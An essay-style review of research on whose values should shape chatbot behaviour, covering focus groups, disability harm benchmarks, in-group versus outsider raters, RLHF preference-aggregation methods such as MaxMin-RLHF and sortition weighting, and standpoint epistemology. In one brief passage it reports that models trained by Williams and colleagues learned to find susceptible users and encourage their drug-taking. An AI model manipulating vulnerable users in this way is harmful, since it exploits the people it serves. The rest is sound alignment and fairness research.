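*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, held eight online focus groups with 44 Americans: 12 women, 11 African Americans, 12 Southeast Asians and nine Latino or Latina participants. Each group discussed short dialogues between a user and a chatbot, which the researchers had picked because it was unclear whether the chatbot's answers were acceptable. The researchers turned the participants' comments into 38 rules and compared these with rules that developers had written for the models Claude, Sparrow and Llama 2.

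The lists had different priorities, and each side had overlooked something. About 21% of the entries in the community list were about impartiality, compared with 4% for Sparrow and none for the other two. Avoiding harm accounted for 11% of the community list and between 31% and 73% of the developers' lists. Two of the developers' lists had rules about privacy or other human rights, but the community list had none. It also had no rules about AI systems seeking power.

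Some participants clearly drew on experience. When a chatbot explained the "digital divide" by saying that African Americans had less access to computers, one participant said the chatbot had left out that states "don't provide the same services to black schools". But all four communities also asked for accurate facts with sources, which almost anyone might want. Bergman and colleagues ran no focus group with people from the majority, and the developers had not written their rules in response to the same dialogues. So the differences between the participants' views and the developers' rules could come from the participants' backgrounds or from the way the researchers questioned them.

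Disabled people had a larger part in *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a test of whether chatbots harm disabled users. The Microsoft researchers recruited more than 100 disabled people through an employee network, held five workshops with them, and used what they learned to define 12 kinds of harm. They put 175 prompts to three models. Four annotators with lived experience of disability judged the 525 answers, two to each answer, and a fifth rater settled disagreements. They classed 23.6% of the answers as harmful. One automated filter flagged only 1% of the answers the annotators had labelled harmful, and another flagged only 2%.

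Kim and colleagues conclude that people with lived experience of disability notice faults that standard evaluation misses. But one of the filters was a hate-speech detector and the other a general moderation tool, so neither is a good guide to what an attentive person without a disability would notice. One chatbot told a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done, and most sighted people would surely object to that too. In a better example, a user with agoraphobia asked for everything that could go wrong outdoors and received a thorough list. The list may look like a good answer to someone who has never had agoraphobia, but someone who has may see that it could make the fear worse.

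The fifth rater, the study's only human comparison, was an expert in making models misbehave but had no lived experience of disability. This rater called 86 of the 143 disputed answers safe but saw only the disputed answers, so the study can't show how many of the clearer harms an outsider would have missed. Each annotator gave the highest harm ratings to categories close to their own disability, which suggests that lived experience helps mainly with related harms. An annotator with low vision, for example, may have no special insight into what harms a Deaf user.

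Companies also need to act on what people tell them. Rizvi's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, reviewed research on robots for autistic people and found that 90% of the studies left out autistic people's perspectives. Earlier work had found that autistic children prefer robots that do not look human, but only 13.9% of the studies used such robots. Rizvi also interviewed 16 people who build humanlike AI. Some did not see accessibility and neurodiversity as their responsibility, and those who did often lacked the money or organisational support to do much about them. A separate test compared how well four language models and human annotators recognised hostile language about autism, which shows what the models miss but not what non-autistic people miss.

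The result that most challenges the stress-testing argument comes from *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026). The researchers asked 110 disabled people to mark and correct ableist language, which treats disabled people as lesser, in short stories about characters with a disability similar to their own. One story praised a blind woman's "sense of accomplishment" when her coffee was ready. The researchers combined the participants' comments into one set of notes for each story and had the language model GPT-4o write another. More than 100 other disabled people then rated both sets, believing an AI had written both.

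Participants agreed with the AI's notes and the human notes equally often, 72.3% of the time. When asked which set they preferred overall, 43.9% chose the AI's, 23.4% chose the human one, and the rest had no preference. Style probably explains much of the preference for the AI's notes. Participants found them clearer and more consistent, while the human set had been pieced together and condensed with GPT-4o's help. Some participants thought the human notes showed more feeling and a better understanding of disabled people's lives.

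Members of a group also sometimes missed the problem. Some participants in the second study said they had seen nothing wrong with a story until they read the notes. For the first study, the researchers chose stories that pilot readers with the same disability had called ableist. Even so, in two of the seven disability groups, no more than half the participants thought their story as a whole was ableist.

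Smith and colleagues had no comparison group without disabilities, so they too can't say what outsiders would have missed. But their results weaken the case for recruiting people to find faults that others have already described at length. GPT-4o presumably learned about ableist language partly from what disabled people had written, so it would be much less useful for finding a fault that nobody has written about yet.

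### Comparing members with outsiders

A few studies gave the same material to members of a group and to outsiders. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, asked 130 disabled people and a smaller group without disabilities to score social media comments for ableism. In *STAR* (2024), raters judged whether a chatbot had broken rules against hate speech and discriminatory stereotypes, and some raters belonged to the group being targeted. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) asked people to identify the emotions in other people's posts. Unusually, this task had a right answer, because the researchers could compare each guess with the emotion the writer had expressed.

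| Study | What it measured | Members of the group | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phutane and colleagues | Average score given to ableist comments | 7.15 | 6.19 |
| *STAR* | Dialogues that raters said broke a rule | 45% | 30% |
| *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* | Share of the writers' emotions that the median rater found | 60% | 56% |

Group members noticed more than outsiders in all three studies, but outsiders still noticed a good deal. People without disabilities recognised that the comments were ableist but thought them somewhat milder than disabled people did, and both groups gave harmless comments almost the same low scores. In *STAR*, outsiders flagged rule-breaking two-thirds as often as members did, and the gap was statistically significant only for hate speech. Members in that study were also no better than outsiders at provoking a chatbot into attacking the members' own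 group.

Members of a group do not always see more harm in posts about it than outsiders do. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, collected ratings from 828 Americans on 6,822 social media posts about eight groups, including Black people, Muslims and women. Each post had six ratings, three of them from members of the group it discussed. Members and outsiders disagreed about 27.5% of the posts, and outsiders more often called a post toxic. Posts about Asian people were an exception, since outsiders more often missed harm that Asian raters saw. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) likewise reports only a mild tendency for raters to judge hatred of their own group more severely, with significant differences for 16 of 29 characteristics such as age and religion.

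So members of a group can also tell a developer when a system is too cautious. If only outsiders decide what counts as an insult, a chatbot might refuse to repeat a joke about a group even though the group's members enjoy it.

These studies all concern offensive language or emotion, where everyone can at least read the words. None of them tests advice, such as the list of outdoor dangers, where an outsider may not know how it will affect the reader. Experience might matter more there, but nobody can tell from these results.

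In an essay on city planning, *The Importance of Peripheral Vision*, Treviranus argues that it takes an enormous number of average people to raise every threat to a plan, but only a few people from the margins. The arithmetic supports this if the developer picks the right group, but that doesn't mean the developer has to recruit those people for every test. Once a developer knows about a fault, its own staff can usually check for it. Treviranus, for example, learned about the backwards wheelchair from a friend and then tried it out herself. Using staff also spares people from serving repeatedly as test instruments, which some disabled scholars object to.

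### Repairs that help or burden other people

The kerb cut, a small ramp between pavement and road, is the standard example of a repair made for one group that also helps others. It lets wheelchair users cross the street, and parents with prams and travellers with suitcases use it too. But blind people often rely on the edge of the kerb to tell where the road begins, and a smooth ramp removes that warning. Many cities replace the warning with bumpy paving, which can make the crossing uncomfortable for some wheelchair users.

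Treviranus says that designing for the margins will not make things worse for the majority and will cost less in the long run, but her essay gives no figures. In her talk she mentions an early experiment, the "lawnmower of justice", which cuts away the peak of the bell curve so that a learning system has to take the edges into account. She reports, again without figures, that systems that give weight to the edges cope better with change and surprise.

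Repairs are most likely to help everyone when people can ignore them. Grindr's disguised icon has no downside for users who leave it switched off. Disappearing messages are less simple, because they protect someone whose messages could lead to arrest but can erase proof that a person being threatened may need. Rigot says that evidence of prosecutions of queer people, and requests from their lawyers, influenced WhatsApp's latest options for deleting messages automatically.

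A chatbot's default behaviour is harder still, because everyone gets it unless they ask for something else. Participants in *STELA* wanted fuller answers, with context, sources and more than one point of view. *DisaBench* counts very long answers as a harm because they can overload people who process information differently. Both positions are reasonable, and a developer who recruited from only one of these groups would probably make the chatbot worse for the other. A short answer with an offer of more detail might suit both, but a developer would need to know about the conflict to think of it.

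Attempts to protect a group can also burden that group. The language models that Rizvi tested relied on keywords, so they often misclassified what autistic people wrote in their own communities, while missing real abuse. A company that used these models as moderators could silence autistic people. Phutane and colleagues describe a comment explaining that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur and hurts them. Disabled raters gave the comment an average ableism score of 1.33, while Claude gave it 6.6. In Smith and colleagues' study, one Deaf participant complained that a correction had removed any mention of the character's Deafness and made the story poorer.

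### When people disagree about what counts as a fault

An engineer who loads a bridge until it collapses already knows that collapse is a failure. The wheelchair test was equally clear, since nobody thinks a car should run over a pedestrian. Developers who elicit values are partly trying to decide what should count as a failure, and people at the margins disagree among themselves about that.

*DisaBench* found limited agreement among its annotators, averaging 0.31 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed most about physical danger and stereotyping, and least about pity (0.09) and about ignoring a disability where it matters (0.18). Kim and colleagues think the low scores reflect real disagreement among disabled people, because the same instructions produced much better agreement on other harms. With only four annotators, individual temperament might also explain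 some of it. Either way, if some disabled people find an answer kind and others find it pitying, recruiting more of them would not make it a clear fault.

Researchers who need a standard have to decide whose judgment counts as correct. Suvarna and colleagues use the targeted group's ratings, and report that existing moderation tools were right only 63.6% of the time on average. That figure measures agreement with the group, and would be different if outsiders' ratings were the standard. Williams and colleagues, by contrast, called encouragement to take drugs harmful even though their susceptible users approved of it. Both decisions are easy to defend, but the ratings alone could not have settled either.

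A developer deciding whether its chatbot should ever alert a third party would face the same difficulty. Suppose a former patient says that after the app mentioned the police, she closed it and told nobody about her plans. She has reported a possible fault, and the developer can find out whether other people do the same. If she adds that a chatbot should never contact anyone without an adult's consent, even to save a life, she is proposing a standard. Her experience may give her good reasons for it, but a man whose brother died after a chatbot kept his secret may have good reasons for the opposite one. Interviews with 30 former patients might well show that alerts drive people away, but they can't show how many people the developer should be willing to drive away to save one.

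## What happens to minority answers when a model is trained?

A developer can recruit hundreds of former patients, learn what they object to, and still train a chatbot whose behavior doesn't reflect their objections. Oversampling can also change the chatbot in ways the developer didn't intend, because people who make up a tenth of its users may supply a third of its data. The outcome depends on what annotators record and on the rule that combines their answers.

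Suppose some users tell a chatbot that they are sleeping badly and feel hopeless. Response A includes a checklist of warning signs, while response B offers sympathy and a helpline number. For 90% of these users the checklist is mildly useful, so A is worth 1 to each of them. The other 10% have spent time on a locked psychiatric ward, and the checklist reminds them of the questions staff asked before detaining them. A is worth −4 to each of them, because some will close the app and not seek help elsewhere. B is worth 0 to everyone. These values are hypothetical, and comparing them assumes that a developer can weigh one person's loss against another's gain.

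If annotators report these values and the developer averages them, A scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4), or 0.5, and beats B. If the developer oversamples the minority to 30% and counts everyone equally, A scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−4), or −0.5, and B wins. B overtakes A once the minority exceeds 20% of the sample. If the developer weights the answers so that the minority counts for 10% again, A wins.

Annotators usually choose between two responses, though. A gets 90% of the choices from a proportional sample and 70% from the oversampled one, so it wins in both. For B to win in the proportional sample, each minority member's choice would have to count more than nine times as much as anyone else's. If values were averaged instead, a weight just over 2.25 would be enough.

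Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst-off person or group does best. Option A leaves the minority at −4 and option B leaves nobody below 0, so B is the maximin choice no matter how many former patients the developer recruits.

| Rule | Minority is 10% of the sample | Minority is 30%, no weights | Minority is 30%, weighted back to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value | A (0.5) | B (−0.5) | A (0.5) |
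| Pairwise choices | A (reward gap 2.2) | A (reward gap 0.85) | A (reward gap 2.2) |
| Maximin | B | B | B |

### How choices become rewards

The reward gaps in the table come from the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which most reward models use. It gives each response a score r and assumes that the probability of someone choosing A over B is

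exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the difference between the scores matters. If 90% of annotators choose A, the best-fitting difference is ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2. If 70% choose A, it is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85.

The reward model receives the user's message and the two responses, but no information about who chose between them. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best-fitting single model therefore predicts an average of the groups' choices, weighted by each group's share of the data. In the example, nine people in ten always prefer A and the tenth never does, but the model predicts that each person prefers A nine times in ten.

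A smaller gap can still affect how often the chatbot gives each response. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for straying too far from its original behaviour, and under the standard penalty the best policy gives each response with a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(r / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If A and B start out equally likely and β is 1, the chatbot gives A 90% of the time with the larger gap and 70% with the smaller one. If β is 0.1, it gives A more than 99.9% of the time in both cases, and the extra recruits have made almost no difference.

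### Recording how much it matters

Pairwise choices don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another, even when everyone agrees on which is better. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the corrected version in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model scores the two improvements as equally large.

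Their remedy is to ask annotators how much they would pay for the better response. Five annotators did this for more than 25,000 pairs of responses and reported that it took roughly 6% to 10% longer per pair than only choosing. On pairs held back for testing, a model trained on the amounts predicted them with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on choices, so the amounts were not just noise.

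In the checklist example, payments would show that former patients want to avoid A four times as much as other people want to have it. But Whitfill and Slocum are trying to recover one set of preferences, the developer's, which is extension in Coyne's terms. They put annotators on a common scale by dividing each person's figures by the standard deviation of that person's answers. If former patients' figures are four times as large as everyone else's on every question, this turns their −4 for A into −1, and A wins even when former patients make up 30% of the sample. Without this scaling, the results could favour people with more money to spend.

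Choices do contain some information about intensity if people choose less consistently when they care less. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model. With the standard amount of noise, someone who values A at 1 chooses it 73% of the time, and someone who values it at −4 chooses it 2% of the time. A wins 66% of comparisons when the minority is 10% of the sample and 52% when it is 30%. B wins most comparisons only once the minority exceeds about 32%, although B has the higher average value once the minority exceeds 20%. Making the checklist twice as harmful would hardly lower the 32% threshold, because former patients already almost never choose it.

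Gölz and colleagues measure the loss as distortion, the best achievable average value divided by the average that training achieves, with all values on a scale from 0 to 1. In a population where the minority is 30%, B averages 0.8 and A averages 0.7, so choosing A gives a distortion of about 1.14. This is mild, but they prove that the distortion of RLHF can be far larger in bad cases, and that no method can always avoid distortion if each person supplies only one comparison. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback, which picks a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in a vote, has the best worst-case guarantee, but it still picks A when there are only two responses.

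Bad cases may be unusual. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites a follow-up, co-written by Haghtalab, whose title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". But even a perfect utilitarian would choose A when former patients are 10% of the population, so measuring average value better would not help them.

### A reward model for each group

Chakraborty and colleagues instead train a separate reward model for each group. If the developer doesn't know who belongs to which group, it chooses how many groups to use and starts with a rough reward model for each. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. During reinforcement learning, the developer repeatedly finds the group whose reward model scores the chatbot lowest and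 adjusts the chatbot to raise that score.

Their case for this rests on what they call an impossibility result. They compare a group's score under a chatbot trained with a single reward model to its score under one trained for that group alone, and prove that under certain assumptions

gap ≥ (λ / 64β²L) × (ε(1 − η) / D²)

Here η is the group's share of the data and ε measures how much its choices differ from other people's. The other terms depend on the models and the training. Raising a group's share from 10% to 30% lowers this minimum gap by about 22%. The gap disappears only if the group supplies all the data or wants what everyone else wants.

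The result is less damning than its name suggests. No single chatbot can give two opposed groups what each likes best, so maximin leaves a gap too. If maximin selects B, each member of the majority loses 1.

Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play annotators from two groups with different tastes and varied the groups' sizes. When the groups were equal, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. This fell to 49% when the first group was twice as large and to 42%, worse than guessing, when it was ten times as large. They tested MaxMin-RLHF with equal numbers from each group, and the trained chatbot beat the original model 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. With a single reward model trained on an equal split, the figures were 56% and 52%. With a ten-to-one split they were 55% and 45%, but that comparison is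 less fair because the groups' sizes differed as well as the method. The test of MaxMin-RLHF used only 50 prompts.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, point out that a reward model trained only on a small group's answers will be inaccurate. They repeated another of the MaxMin experiments, in which a model completed film reviews for a majority that wanted them positive and a minority that wanted them short. The minority came close to parity only when it supplied about 20% of the data. This gives developers a practical reason to oversample, since a group that makes up 2% of users would need ten times its natural share to reach that level. Under maximin, the extra recruits would make the group's reward model more accurate without giving the group more votes.

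SharedRep-RLHF reduces the need for those recruits. It treats each group's reward as a mix of traits that all groups respond to:

reward for group u = w₁ × trait 1 + w₂ × trait 2 + …

The developer learns the traits from everyone's answers and needs the group's own answers only to estimate the weights w. Former patients, for example, might care about clarity and warmth, as other people do, but weight them differently. The developer then applies maximin to the resulting rewards, as before.

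Mukherjee and colleagues compared the two methods on film reviews and maths problems. In the film test, the majority now wanted short reviews and the minority wanted positive, short ones. In the maths test, both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority preferred them brief and the minority preferred detailed explanations. The table gives the minority's average score. When each group's preferences were known perfectly, maximin training scored 0.808 on films and 0.415 on maths.

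| Minority's share of the data | Films, MaxMin | Films, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing helped most when the minority was tiny. On maths, MaxMin did better once the minority reached 15%, presumably because the group then had enough data of its own. The groups in both tests were formulas, and the researchers built a shared taste into each pair. If only people who have been detained react badly to a checklist, the developer will learn nothing about that reaction from other people's answers and will need more former patients.

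### Juries and panels

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that lets a developer choose whose predicted ratings count. It used 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 annotators had rated for toxicity. A developer might specify a jury of twelve, with three seats reserved for Black women. The system fills each seat with a randomly chosen annotator who matches it, predicts each annotator's rating and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the median result.

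If a jury of twelve averaged its members' values, it would choose response A with two former patients (10 − 8 = 2) and response B with three (9 − 12 = −3). If the jurors voted instead, B would win only with at least seven former patients. The developer can also change the jury's composition by topic, for example by reserving three seats for former patients when a user mentions suicidal thoughts and none when the user asks for a recipe.

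The method predicts each individual's rating, which made it considerably more accurate. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, its predictions differed from an individual's actual rating by 0.61 on average. The average error was 0.81 for a version that used only raters' group memberships and 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that did not account for who was rating.

Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 online moderators to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the designs. Compared with the original data, these juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people, and they changed 14% of the classifications. The moderators could specify only gender, race and politics, so the study doesn't show how many seats they would have given to disabled people. The system doesn't allow juries to include a group with too few annotators in the data, so a developer still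 has to recruit enough annotators from that group first.

Sortition, the random selection of citizens for a public role, can correct an unintended imbalance in a sample. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) applied it to the PRISM data in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They used US population figures to set quotas for seven characteristics, including age, religion and education but not disability. An algorithm then built a lottery over panels of 145 people that met the quotas to within 10%. The algorithm maximized the lowest chance of selection for any person, then the next lowest, and so on.

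Sana and colleagues used the lottery in two ways. For the "hard panel", they drew one panel and trained a model only on its members' answers. For the "soft panel", they kept all 1,394 people and weighted each one by their chance of selection. In both, a person's total influence did not depend on how many comparisons they had made. If Lᵢ is the average training loss on person i's comparisons, πᵢ is that person's chance of selection and k is the panel size, the soft panel minimises

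(1/k) × Σ πᵢLᵢ

which is also what the hard panel minimises on average over many draws.

The researchers trained Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.2 then ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions according to the public constitution from *Collective Constitutional AI*. For the largest model, the hard panel beat training on everyone's unweighted answers in 61.8% of comparisons, while the soft panel did so in 52.0%.

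The difference is odd because the two methods have the same average objective, and better representation may not fully explain it. The researchers drew only one panel, which may have produced better results by chance. The hard-panel model also trained on its 5,737 comparisons about 20 times, while the other models trained on 57,750 comparisons twice. When the researchers shortened the hard-panel model's training so that it changed about as much as the others, the ranking stayed the same and the gaps narrowed a little. The panel matched US demographics, but only 56 of its 145 members had taken part from the United States. According to its abstract, a newer version, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adds a second dataset, and the correction is "useful but dataset-dependent".

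For the checklist, sortition would have the same effect as a pollster's weights. If the quotas covered former patients, a pool that was 30% former patients would yield a panel that was about 10% former patients, and response A would win under averaging.

### Who answers and how the developer counts

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how much the choice of raters matters compared with more technical decisions. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, giving 27,375 ratings in total. The researchers trained seven models on different groups' ratings, or on the same ratings processed in different ways, and had GPT-4o-mini score the models' responses.

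| Comparison | Quality measured | Difference in effect |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings or men's | Toxicity | 0.035 |
| White participants' ratings or Black participants' | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |
| Liberals' ratings or conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| Five-point scale or binary scale | Toxicity | 0.044 |
| Every rating or the majority's rating | Toxicity | 0.084 |
| Every rating or only unanimous ones | Toxicity | 0.203 |

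Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than models trained on men's. Models were more emotionally aware when trained on ratings from liberal rather than conservative participants, and from White rather than Black participants. Using a five-point scale affected toxicity slightly more than the raters' gender did, and keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote affected it more than twice as much as gender did. A developer that recruits carefully but then takes a majority vote may lose more by doing so than it gained from the recruitment.

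Part of the difference between counting methods may come from how much data each one keeps. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses, so keeping only unanimous ratings discards most of the data. The amount of data doesn't explain why majority voting did worse, because averaging also leaves one figure per response and did almost as well as keeping every rating (the effects were −0.158 for majority voting, −0.229 for averaging and −0.242 for keeping every rating). Unlike a majority vote, an average preserves some trace of a strong minority objection.

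But Ali and colleagues measured whether the models became less toxic, not whether they gave each group what it wanted. Black participants had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than White participants did, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. Perhaps a model changes less when the people rating it are already satisfied. Former patients might likewise want a chatbot that an automated judge would mark down.

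### Who counts as the worst-off group?

Under maximin, the chatbot's behaviour depends on how the developer defines the groups, but not on how many people it recruits from each. If the developer groups people by age, and 10% of every age band has been detained, A is worth an average of 0.5 to the people in each band, and maximin chooses A. Former patients benefit from maximin only if the developer treats them as a group.

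People inside the group may also disagree. A value of −4 could be the average of half the former patients at −9 and half at 1, in which case maximin removes a checklist that half of them find useful. Ali and colleagues found plenty of disagreement about toxicity within every group they compared, with agreement ranging from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, where 1 would be perfect. Splitting the former patients into two groups would protect those who suffer most, but would leave fewer answers to learn from in each group.

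An arbitrary choice of zero point can even change which group counts as worst off. Pairwise choices show the difference between a group's scores for A and B, but not the scores themselves. The example sets B at 0 for both groups. If the developer sets A at 0 instead, B is worth −1 to the majority and 4 to the minority, so the majority is now worst off under B and maximin chooses A. Recruiting more people can't settle which zero is right. The developer has to decide what counts as an acceptable outcome for each group and measure that group's scores from that point.

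Under maximin, a tiny group or a measurement error can also determine the choice. If A were worth 1 to 999 people in every 1,000 and −0.1 to the other one, maximin would reject it. Suppose the developer divides people into 20 groups, A is worth 0.5 to every group, and each group's estimate has a standard error of 0.5. The chance that at least one estimate falls below zero is 1 − 0.841²⁰, or about 97%, and maximin would then reject a response that every group likes. Sampling four times as many people from each group would halve the standard error and cut that chance to about 37%. Oversampling therefore helps, provided recruits belong to the groups they claim to. If fewer than one in five supposed former patients had really been detained and the rest valued A at 1, the group's average would be positive and maximin would choose A.

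A developer can choose a rule between averaging and maximin. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes a welfare measure with one setting for how strongly it favours people who are doing badly and separate weights for groups that deserve priority. The paper uses this measure to decide whose feedback to collect on a limited budget. With the checklist, a developer could count each former patient's value three times. This would favour B, but a group that disliked A only slightly could not veto it. The developer would still have to defend the number three, which raises the moral question of what the worst-off are owed.

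### Letting users choose

If every user could pick between A and B, the majority would get 1, the minority would get 0, and the average would be 0.9, better than either response alone. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls a model that can adopt different perspectives on request "steerably pluralistic". For matters like tone or length, such a model probably removes the need for a single rule.

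It works less well for the checklist, because people in distress rarely begin by changing their settings. If A is the default and half of the former patients switch to B, the average is 0.7, but the other half still lose the full 4. If B is the default and half of the majority switch to A, nobody is harmed, but the average is only 0.45. A is the better default by average value and B is better by maximin, so the developer faces the original choice again.

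The chatbot could try to work out which response a user needs, but the models Williams and colleagues trained used the same ability to find susceptible users and encourage their habits. It could instead ask users whether they are former patients, but Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering by broad attributes can stereotype people. A former patient who likes checklists would get the response that suits the average former patient.

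Someone also has to decide what users may change. Sorensen and colleagues accept that developers may want to rule out some perspectives. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that a non-negotiable minimum must come before people's preferences, even though it would exclude many of their actual preferences. A setting that stops the chatbot from ever alerting a relative also affects the relative, so the user's choice can't settle whether to offer it.

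Sometimes a developer can avoid the conflict by writing a better response. Response C might offer sympathy and ask whether the user wants a list of warning signs. Suppose C is worth 0.8 to the majority, who have to ask for the list, and 0.2 to former patients, who can decline it. C's average value is 0.74, which is higher than that of A or B, and C also wins under maximin. But a developer that counts only pairwise choices would still train the chatbot to give A, because 90% of annotators slightly prefer A to C.

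## Does being vulnerable or unusual give someone a stronger claim to shape AI?

A developer that counts each former patient's answer three times should explain why to everyone whose answer counts once. It could argue that former patients know things other people don't, have more to lose, have been ignored in the past, or are worse off. These reasons support different policies. For example, people with rare knowledge need a chance to explain it, but that doesn't require giving them a larger vote.

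### Knowledge

The argument from knowledge draws on standpoint theory, which Sandra Harding and other feminist scholars developed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, they wanted research to begin from women's lived experience, especially of caring work. Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, states the theory's central idea as an "inversion thesis" that socially marginalised people may know some things better than privileged people. If so, a developer that wants to know how its chatbot harms people should consult more people whom institutions already treat badly.

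Wylie illustrates the thesis with Blanche, a Black domestic worker in a murder mystery by Barbara Neely. Blanche's rich white employers talk in front of her as if she weren't there, and she cleans up their messes and empties their rubbish. Other domestic workers tell her about the family's debts and feuds. She has learned to judge employers' characters quickly because her living depends on it. She works out the crime before almost anyone else.

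But Wylie insists that belonging to a group doesn't automatically give anyone more knowledge. Workers in a Mexican export factory may understand exactly how managers squeeze work out of them but lack the information to explain why the company moved the factory there from West Virginia. Wylie therefore distinguishes a social location, which people simply occupy, from a standpoint, which is a critical understanding of that location that they have to achieve. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, adds that some marginalised people sincerely accept an ideology that oppresses them, which wouldn't happen if the knowledge came automatically.

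A developer should therefore look for more than group membership. Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024) lists three possible sources of the advantage: more informative experiences, stronger incentives to learn, and contact with others in the same position. A former patient who has discussed their experiences with other patients has all three.

Critics can accept all this but deny that such knowledge extends to values. A former patient may know that a checklist frightens people, but that doesn't make her an authority on what a chatbot ought to do. The philosopher Lidal Dror argues that oppression is wrong largely because of objective features, such as unequal treatment, which outsiders can in principle recognise too. Vanello (2025) explains in *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness* that Dror wants to hold outsiders responsible for their ignorance, which would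 be harder if only victims could understand the wrong.

Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, thinks the advantage extends to moral questions. While teaching philosophy in an English prison, Chamberlain met a man who had not been offered a boiled egg in several years inside and considered this an injustice. Chamberlain believed him without fully understanding why it was unjust. Going without an egg is trivial for someone who can buy one tomorrow but may be much worse for a prisoner who has already endured many humiliations, and someone who has never lived that way is badly placed to judge how much worse. Chamberlain also doubts that people can usually explain such judgments on the spot. A developer that discards ratings because they lack a good written explanation could therefore lose some of the most informative ones.

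The philosopher David Borman accepts that outsiders should defer to such testimony but denies that marginalised people have any special advantage, because he argues that everyone is the best judge of their own interests. Chamberlain replies that marginalised people also learn how one harm makes another worse. For example, people with Down syndrome and their families know what it is like to hear strangers repeatedly underestimate their lives.

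Nick's testimony is good evidence that the missing eggs humiliated him, but weaker evidence about whether the prison should spend its next pound on eggs or heating, because that also depends on what other prisoners need. The same is true of former patients' objections to the checklist. In Coyne's terms, the argument shows that their answers are valuable as evidence but doesn't settle whether they should also carry authority.

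Vanello argues more narrowly that people who have been wronged can know something others cannot. People listen to Holocaust survivors, even though historians may know more about how the Holocaust happened, because survivors can convey what it is to build a life around having been wronged in that way. Vanello does not claim that this puts them in a better position overall. Detained patients may have similar knowledge, which a developer would learn sooner from a long conversation than from a thousand ratings.

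### Judging a life from inside or outside

Health economists have long disputed a similar question, which is whether the general public or people with a health condition should judge how bad it is. Many health services measure the benefit of treatment in quality-adjusted life years, which multiply each year of life by a number between 0 (as bad as being dead) and 1 (full health). One way to set the number for a condition such as paralysis is to ask people to imagine living with it for ten years, then ask how many of those years they would give up to spend the rest in full health. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence relies on answers from the general public, most of whom have never had the condition. Sweden's pharmaceutical benefits agency has preferred answers from people who have it.

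Those who favor using the public's answers point out that the public pays for the health service, and that anyone might fall ill, so healthy people are choosing insurance for themselves. Those who favor using patients' answers reply that healthy people are guessing what illness is like. The choice matters because patients often rate their condition as less bad than the public does, and higher ratings do not always help patients.

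Suppose the public values a year with a condition at 0.5 of a healthy year, and patients value it at 0.8. A cure that gives someone ten healthy years instead of ten years with the condition is worth 5 quality-adjusted years by the public's figure and 2 by the patients'. A treatment that lets someone with the condition live ten years longer is worth 5 by the public's figure and 8 by the patients'. Using patients' own ratings would strengthen their claim to life-saving care but weaken their claim to a cure. Some economists suggest telling members of the public what patients report before asking for their valuations. This would use patients' knowledge without giving them the final decision.

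Disabled people's ratings of their own lives can differ widely from outsiders' ratings. For *The disability paradox* (1999), Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% described their quality of life as good or excellent, though nearly half did not. The researchers called this a paradox because most outsiders assume such lives are undesirable. In other research cited in *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?*, over 70% of stroke survivors called their health good or excellent.

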